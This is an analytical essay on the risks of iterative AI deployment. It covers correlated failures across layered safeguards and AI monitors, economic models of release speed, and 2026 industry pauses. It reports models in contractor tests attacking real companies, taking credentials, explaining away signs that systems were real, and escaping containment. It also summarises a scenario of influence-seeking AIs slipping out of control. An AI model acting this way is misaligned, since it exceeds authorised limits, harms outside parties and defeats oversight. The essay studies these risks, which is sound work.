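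These examples hold the risk at each step fixed. A shared fault in how developers correct their systems can do more harm, because it changes the risks themselves. In the earlier case, the first step carries a 0.1% risk and the hazard would grow by half at each step without fixes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that developers remove half the hazard between steps, and a 10% chance that they remove only a fifth, perhaps because they have been measuring the wrong thing. The average correction rate of 47% gives a total risk of about 0.5% over 50 steps, but the true rate is either 50% or 20%. The total risk is 0.4% at the higher rate and close to 100% at the lower one. Weighted by their probabilities, these give an estimate that should be about 10%.

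If the correction rate varied at random from step to step, good steps would mostly make up for bad ones, and 0.5% would be about right. The twentyfold difference comes entirely from repeating the same mistake at every step.

### Layers of defence

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 statement that it layers its defences so that "all of them would need to fail" for a safety incident to occur, an idea it took from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. Some layers train the model to hold core safety values, handle conflicting instructions, stay reliable under uncertainty and resist adversarial inputs. Others, such as monitoring and information security, operate outside the model. OpenAI claims only that stacking layers reduces the odds of failure. That is true unless the layers always fail together, but the claim does not specify how large the reduction is.

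Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together 0.1% of the time. In the 1970s, the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to correct such figures for shared causes, called the *beta-factor model*. The analyst assigns a share β of a component's failures to a common cause and treats the rest as random, according to ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*. The analyst also assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*.

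If β is 10%, each layer has a 1% chance of failing from the common cause and a 9% chance of failing by itself. The chance that all three fail is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09³ = 1.07%

This is about eleven times the figure for independent layers. The table shows the effect of adding more layers of the same quality.

| Number of layers | All layers fail, if independent | If 10% of failures share a cause | If all failures share a cause |
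|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1% | 1.80% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 10% |

When a tenth of failures share a cause, adding a fourth layer gives almost no extra protection, and neither does adding six more. Reducing the shared fraction, β, helps much more. If β were 1% instead of 10%, three layers would fail together only about 0.2% of the time.

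Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the two extremes for ten layers, one in ten billion and one in ten, to argue that the risk from AI depends heavily on how much safety methods have in common. They compared seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Three relatively cheap methods were training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions:

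- AI becomes extremely capable, or its capability jumps.
- Models start deceiving people early in their training.
- Training on some narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Dung and Mai found more variety among methods that companies use less. For example, having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge might expose deception that editing a model's internal representations would miss, and editing might work when the judge could not follow the debate. They call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on their judgment of each method rather than on experiments. It still gives a reason to doubt that OpenAI's four kinds of training count as separate layers, since they all shape one model by similar means.

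Nobody has a record of failed AI safeguards long enough to estimate β. Plant engineers have some history of failed pumps and valves, but even they need special methods for software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) applies one such method to digital control systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. If three layers each fail once in 1,000 attempts and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion attempts. By the rule of three, it would take about three million trials without a joint failure just to rule out a joint failure rate as high as one in a million.

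OpenAI says it tests its defences end to end as well as separately. End-to-end tests are the right way to look for shared failures, but they will find only the fairly common ones.

### Programs that fail together

Duplicated hardware can be very reliable because physical parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this does not automatically apply to software, whose faults come from its design. Some engineers nevertheless hoped to make critical software safe by having separate teams write the same program, running every version at once and accepting the majority answer.

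Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if the versions failed independently.

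Versions written at different universities still failed together more often than expected by chance. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. The programmers had made some of the same mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one of them looked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

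About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may catch individual slips more easily and leave behind the misconceptions that many people share. If so, learning from failures during iterative deployment might improve every layer of a defence without making the whole much safer. In the earlier example, three layers had a 1% shared chance of failure and each had a 9% chance of its own. If developers remove nine tenths of the unshared failures, each layer fails only 1.9% of the time instead of 10%. Someone who assumed independence would put the joint risk at 0.0007%, but it would actually fall only from 1.07% to 1.00%.

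Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had tested, which was much smaller than most real systems. Some supporters of the majority-vote approach disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed the same test in 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from a few kinds of bug, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

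Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than two thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average for a group of three would have been below one. A developer could reasonably use such groups to cut failures by two thirds, but claiming a reduction of several hundredfold would greatly overstate the benefit.

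*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found much the same across 224 programming problems and 12 language models. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, they achieved less than 30% of that gain. Using different models is therefore better than using one model repeatedly, but their failures are still far from independent.

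### Language models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with about 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

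Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. If the same is true of safety, developers may be making successive models more alike as they fix mistakes, and β would rise as AI improves.

Part of this agreement has other explanations. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and would tempt people too. The test's answer key also contains errors, and two excellent models will give the same "wrong" answer when the key is mistaken. This could explain some of the extra agreement among accurate models. These explanations are less convincing for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

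*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. It suggests that shared training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture explain the correlations. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Errors would therefore be correlated even among forecasters with nothing in common except the events.

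Shared errors matter most when one AI checks another, as OpenAI's monitors do. Kim and colleagues had a language model grade other models' answers, then compared its grades with the correct answers. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

A monitor with this weakness could do well in testing but badly in use. Suppose it misses 5% of the misbehaviour that researchers plant, but half of the misbehaviour that the agent doesn't recognise as wrong, because the monitor and the agent learned from the same data. Its miss rate for that kind of misbehaviour would be ten times the measured rate. Nobody has shown that real monitors are this bad. The studies of correlated errors cover exam questions, forecasts and short programs. A monitor also has a different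 task from the agent it watches, which should make their errors less correlated.

### One contractor and several companies

In 2026 a single fault led to failures at several AI companies. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that Irregular, an Israeli startup with about 45 employees, tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before release. One of its tests measured whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company's database. The engineers made up the company's name and did not notice that it matched a real web domain. The test environment also had internet access.

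Most runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a handful in which models attacked the real site, took credentials and got into a production database. The company says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, which made them hard to spot among the many legitimate simulated attacks.

Meta said in August that one of its models had exploited a security hole in an outside service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reported that Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. The Indian Express describes an OpenAI model in one of Irregular's tests that attacked a website with the same name as its fictional target. This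 was separate from the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents found their own way out.

Anthropic's breaches also belong here, some more clearly than others. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, writes that a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular left machines running Claude online while the models were told they had no access. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. In the first incident, which involved four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared a name with the fictional one. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public index. In the third, an internal model that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 other systems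 and broke into one. All three incidents required an internet connection that should not have been there, but only the first also depended on the shared name.

The failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came mainly from one badly configured test, though someone counting by company might think they confirmed one another. Counting companies is useful for judging how much harm was done, and counting causes for judging how much had to be fixed. But counting causes can also make the harm sound smaller. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of using ambiguous language to make several compromises sound like a single incident, according to The Blaze. Irregular would not tell Martin whether the fault had affected other clients.

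The models also shared a tendency to explain away evidence that they were dealing with real systems, which correcting the test environment does not fix. In all four of the Opus runs, Claude eventually found evidence that the system was real and kept going, and in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the test. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and decided it was not, partly because the computer's date was 2026. Irregular says that different models mistook the real domain for part of the exercise.

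Outside testing is another layer that should catch what a developer misses. If several developers hire the same small firm, a dangerous ability that its tests miss in one model may go unnoticed in the others too.

### Many automated systems failing at once

The Irregular breaches did limited damage because few runs went wrong and everything else kept working. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a shared failure could become impossible to recover from. In this scenario, people gradually hand over more of the economy and government to AI systems, some of which have learned to seek influence. The influence-seeking systems behave well as long as that brings them influence, so people have little reason to stop using them.

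In this scenario, the world eventually depends so much on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then creates unfamiliar conditions in which a few systems start to misbehave. This makes conditions stranger for the rest, and more of them fail. Some may see that cooperating no longer serves their goals. The systems don't have to plan this together, so the scenario fits the cases in Carlsmith's table where people could not recover from several AIs seeking power at around the same time.

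Christiano added that people may not make an expensive effort to reduce this danger until they have had a clear warning, and that if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized one. Correcting small failures could therefore remove the evidence of a larger problem. It could equally remove the problem itself, and for a long time outside observers would have difficulty telling which had happened.

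Christiano's scenario describes how things might go, but he did not calculate its probability. Smaller chain reactions between automated systems have already happened. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, then recovered most of the loss. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. People still controlled the exchanges and could undo some of the trades, but in Christiano's scenario they could not count on either.

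### When one repair protects many systems

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that a shared fault is also the most efficient kind to fix. Irregular disabled one test, which removed the immediate danger for every client that used it. Irregular says it had resolved the issue before Anthropic made it public.

Developers can find and repair a shared fault much sooner than many separate ones. Suppose 100 AI systems each contain a fault that causes a failure about once every ten months. If the faults are all different, developers have to find and repair 100 of them, and the last one takes more than four years on average to cause its first failure. If all the systems share one fault, the first failure comes after about three days, and one repair protects all 100.

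This works only if the systems fail at different times. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines a common-cause failure as one in which two or more items fail within a specified period because of a single shared cause. Systems can share a fault for years without failing together if separate events trigger it. In Irregular's test, the fault mattered only when a model wandered out of the simulation late in a long run, which happened rarely and in different runs. A war or a financial crash would affect every system at once, and so might a new level of capability that several companies reached within a few weeks. There would then be no time after the first failure to protect the other systems.

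The fix also has to reach every copy of the model, including downloaded weights, and every company whose models have the same fault. Some of these companies may not know about it.

Finally, a repair can itself introduce a shared fault. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Testing a repair on a few systems first is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the rest exposed to the original fault for longer.

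## How fast to release when learning comes from release

A developer that releases models quickly finds out sooner what is wrong with them, but also exposes people to more undiscovered faults. People argued over this trade-off for other technologies long before AI, and their advice depended on how much damage they thought a single mistake could do.

### Trial and error before AI

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that governments should reform society piece by piece, making one limited change, comparing the result with what they expected, and adjusting. If a government redesigned everything at once, nobody could tell which part had caused which effect. Popper assumed that a limited reform does only limited damage, which people can put right.

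David Collingridge was less confident. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he pointed out that a new technology is easy to change while nobody knows its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to reverse. He thought errors could do serious damage, but assumed that people could limit it by choosing technologies they could still abandon. An AI company that took his advice would have a reason to host a model itself instead of publishing the weights.

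The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to rules that forbid a trial until someone has proved it safe. Such rules prevent some accidents, but they also block discoveries that would have made people safer. He wanted society to run many small trials and use the wealth and knowledge they produce to recover from surprises. This assumes that most errors are small enough to recover from. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, had objected that errors with nuclear power might be neither small nor quickly noticed. Wildavsky's point about lost benefits applies to AI too, since a delayed model might have helped to find a medicine or close a security hole. But his method would fail in a catastrophe, because no one would be left who could respond.

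In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering had not caused the disasters people feared. They found that regulators had often started with strong precautions and adjusted them as evidence came in. For example, scientists agreed in 1975 to do the riskier genetic experiments only under strict containment, and the US authorities relaxed their rules in the following years as the feared dangers failed to appear. This strategy allows for a catastrophic worst case, but it assumes that the first precautions will keep any actual error much less severe. AI developers can't assume this, since OpenAI's agents repeatedly got out of closed environments in 2026.

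### Four economic models

Economists have since modeled the same disagreement mathematically. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector decides when to switch to a new, faster-growing technology. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. They assume that society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their model, each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely.

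A sector should switch once

extra output > µ · λ · η · loss

Here *µ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the loss is the long-run cost of a disaster to a sector that cannot switch back. In the paper's example, *µ* starts at 20%, and if the technology is the disastrous kind, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, *µ* has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year.

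In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption takes almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year. A faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, so it is worth waiting longer to find out whether it will. They also find that private firms tend to switch to the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage.

Waiting is so valuable in this model because society learns about the danger in the meantime. But if the danger appears only above some level of capability, society learns nothing about it from years without accidents below that level.

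Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reverses the assumption about learning. In his model, harm can show up only if people use the technology, and the more they use it, the likelier it is to show. There are two periods. If society adopts the technology fully in the first and can abandon it in the second, the expected value is

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

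where *b* is the benefit of using it for one period, *d* is the damage per period if it is harmful, and *δ* is how much the second period counts. Suppose b is 1, d is 4, µ is 30% and δ is 0.9. The first period then has an expected loss of 0.2. But society will abandon the technology if it proves harmful and keep it if it doesn't, which adds 0.63. Adoption is worth 0.43 overall, even though the technology looks like a bad bet to start with.

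If society could not abandon the technology, the second period would repeat the first period's bet, and the total would be a loss of 0.38. The other numbers are the same, so the advice would go from good to bad only because the decision could not be reversed. The table gives Gans's results for how learning changes the best speed of adoption, compared with no learning. In the table, an optimist is someone who thinks the technology is worth using on present evidence.

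| How society learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Some pessimists should adopt the technology faster even when they can't reverse the decision, because a small amount of use may show that it is safe. With the numbers above but µ at 26%, the best first step is to use it at about half of full scale.

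Gans writes mainly about harms that society would survive, such as misinformation and lost jobs. In a catastrophe, d would be much larger. If d were 10,000 times the benefit, even a 0.1% chance of harm would give the first period an expected net loss of nine times the benefit. Learning could not make up for that loss, because it is worth at most one more period's benefit. His argument for speed therefore supports releasing models whose worst failure is recoverable, but it can't show that a particular model is one of them.

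Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow a trial with a limited number of users before full release. If k users are enough to reveal the harm for certain, a trial with n users reveals it with probability

(n/k)^α

where α is less than 1, so small trials are more informative than their size suggests. A trial with 1% of k has a 10% chance of being informative if α is 0.5, and a 63% chance if α is 0.1. They propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an AI system at once or must run a trial, and then use the results to allow wider release or have it withdrawn.

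In the 2023 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that mandatory testing was not enough by itself, but that combining it with legal liability for the developer came close to the best outcome where testing was cheap. In the later version, they no longer rely on liability, because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, who can't observe their beliefs.

In this model, harm to others grows with the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. That assumption is reasonable for fraud or political polarisation, but not for an AI that could escape and copy itself. A single running copy might be enough to cause the worst harm, so a small trial could end as badly as a full release.

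*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. Some side effects appear only when a technology is widely used, and some only after enough years, so neither kind of learning can fully replace the other. In the model, nobody can reduce the scale of the technology once it has grown. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who doesn't know what a company is learning, or how far its interests differ from the public's, gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. This is a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator raises faster or slower as evidence comes in. A company that moves more slowly than the cap allows doesn't weaken this guarantee, because moving slowly keeps open the option of stopping.

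### Learning with less exposure

A developer can widen access to a model in stages and learn different things at each stage, so it can start learning before releasing the model to everyone.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contained tests | Dangerous abilities, and behaviour in situations that testers have thought of | Uses nobody imagined, and faults in a model that recognises tests |
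| Use by staff | Faults in long, real tasks | Criminal misuse, and harm to people unlike the staff |
| Trusted outside users | Problems in other organisations' systems | The ingenuity of determined attackers |
| Gradual public access | Rare faults, new kinds of misuse, and effects of many people using a model at once | Faults that appear only in more capable models |

Gans explains that laboratory learning works better when the thing being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as a building material usually does, than when people change their behaviour in response to it. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change how people treat one another once everyone uses it. In practice, GPT-3 was misused in ways its developer did not foresee.

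Rare faults also take a lot of use to find. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a trial of 10,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires 300,000 sessions. Ten million public sessions would almost certainly reveal it, but would also produce about 100 failures. That may be acceptable if each failure deletes a few files, but not if each could start an epidemic.

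Releasing a model only to trusted users is a useful middle course between withholding it and releasing it to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic released Claude Mythos to a restricted group in April 2026, as an example of the kind of limited trial their model supports. They say that when they first presented the idea, many people found it implausible that companies would hold back a product to learn about its risks. But trusted users are chosen because they are unlikely to attack anyone, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals would do with the model.

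Contained tests would be the least harmful way to learn about the worst faults if containment were reliable. But the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test, so testing can also expose outsiders to danger. Until containment improves, a developer who uses such a test to preview the next step should treat the test as a step with its own risk.

### Whether companies slow down when they find failures

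OpenAI slowed down twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. The second reason means OpenAI was acting partly on what a model might be able to do, before the model had done it.

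The next pause came after a model in training escaped on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In late September it also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

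These decisions are evidence that a large developer will give up time and sales when it finds a serious failure, but weaker evidence that it will do so early enough. OpenAI did not pause in May, when its staff saw agents reaching the internet. It paused only in August, after the agents had broken into another company.

OpenAI now wants developers to have to argue for safety before training continues. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity's risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI describes full safety cases for frontier training as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of incidents. The Insider reports that every research task in which a model acts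 as an agent must now have an approved safety justification.

This moves OpenAI partway from trial and error to the prior proof of safety that Wildavsky opposed. A developer can combine the two by using what it learned from the last model as evidence in the safety case for the next. It then has to explain in writing why that evidence still applies, which it would never have to do if it simply released models and watched what happened. But a company that writes and approves its own safety cases can also wrongly persuade itself that a model is safe, especially when it is in a hurry.

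### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic had once made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for the next level of capability. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed that commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The reason for the condition is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, less careful developers will build the most capable models, and the pause may leave the world no safer. But a company is most likely to lack a lead when several are close together, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The condition would therefore excuse the company from pausing when the pledge would have mattered most.

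Competition also makes short delays damaging to a company. The median leading model stays in the lead for about seven weeks, so a six-week delay can use up most of that time. OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If every company reasons this way, each may slow down less than all of them would like.

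### The dispute over pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to employees', that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever other companies did.

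Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety. President Trump first rejected new guardrails, then on 29 September signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and outside auditors. Courts cannot enforce the accord.

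On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months to check, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for subverting safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

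Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow it enough to get through its most dangerous period. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed, from November to January at the earliest, its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities.

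Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other staff are following. Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated computers, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and says it will extend the delay if security is still not good enough in January. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

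Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and can't check when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it released new models on 9 November. The blogger accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in a share prospectus has legal consequences.

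Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. This rule would add time where AI-assisted research might otherwise shorten it most. Unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, a fixed wait doesn't depend on what anyone learns during it.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The main test for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that more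 capable models are harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. They disagree about whether the same kind of careful work, given somewhat more time, will be enough for much stronger systems.

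### What extra time can do

In the earlier calculation, developers who remove 64% of the hazard in a year remove about 13% in the seven weeks between leading models. If they worked at the same rate but released less often, they would remove more between releases. The table assumes a risk of 0.1% at the first release and a hazard that would otherwise grow by half at each release. The last column shows the results if developers find and remove faults at half the original rate.

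| Weeks between releases | Hazard removed between releases | Total risk over 20 releases | Total at half the rate of correction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 13% | 50% | 93% |
| 14 | 24% | 8% | 50% |
| 21 | 34% | 1.8% | 21% |
| 28 | 43% | 0.7% | 8% |

Doubling the interval from 14 to 28 weeks cuts the total from 8% to 0.7%. But if developers work half as hard on faults during the longer interval, the total stays at 8%. If they do nothing about faults, the danger grows by half at every release, however long they wait. The table also leaves out the state hazard of models already in use, which builds up more when the releases are spread over more time. Twenty releases would take under three years at the fastest pace shown and almost 11 years at the slowest.

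A company can delay a release without slowing its research. If it releases every 14 weeks instead of every seven but keeps improving its models at the same speed, each release combines two steps, and the hazard grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Developers have twice as long to correct two steps' worth of growth, so the risk per release rises as fast over time as before. This is a reason to prefer a delay in training, like Anthropic's, to one that affects only the release date. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase, and waiting helps only if it raises that ratio.

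In Gan's model, the benefit of a pause depends heavily on how the company uses its computers. In his scenario, safety research at its usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month, so six weeks of it would remove about 11%. If the company also moved all its capability research computing to safety, six weeks would remove about 23%. If it instead used all its computing to serve customers, it would still learn something from watching its models in use, but six weeks would remove only about 6%. The rates come from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure what Anthropic's delay will achieve.

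A pause adds the least risk if it comes before models become very dangerous, because the company's current model stays in use while it waits. In the same scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds a cumulative hazard of only 0.018 during the wait and cuts the hazard of all later models by almost two thirds. This assumes that what developers learn from early models still works on later ones.

The final model in that scenario must become about 57 times safer to meet a risk limit of roughly 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Even with all computing devoted to safety, this takes at least 17 months of research. The scenario allows a total of 30 months before a rival could catch up. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the minimum would be about 34 months, and no schedule of pauses could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.
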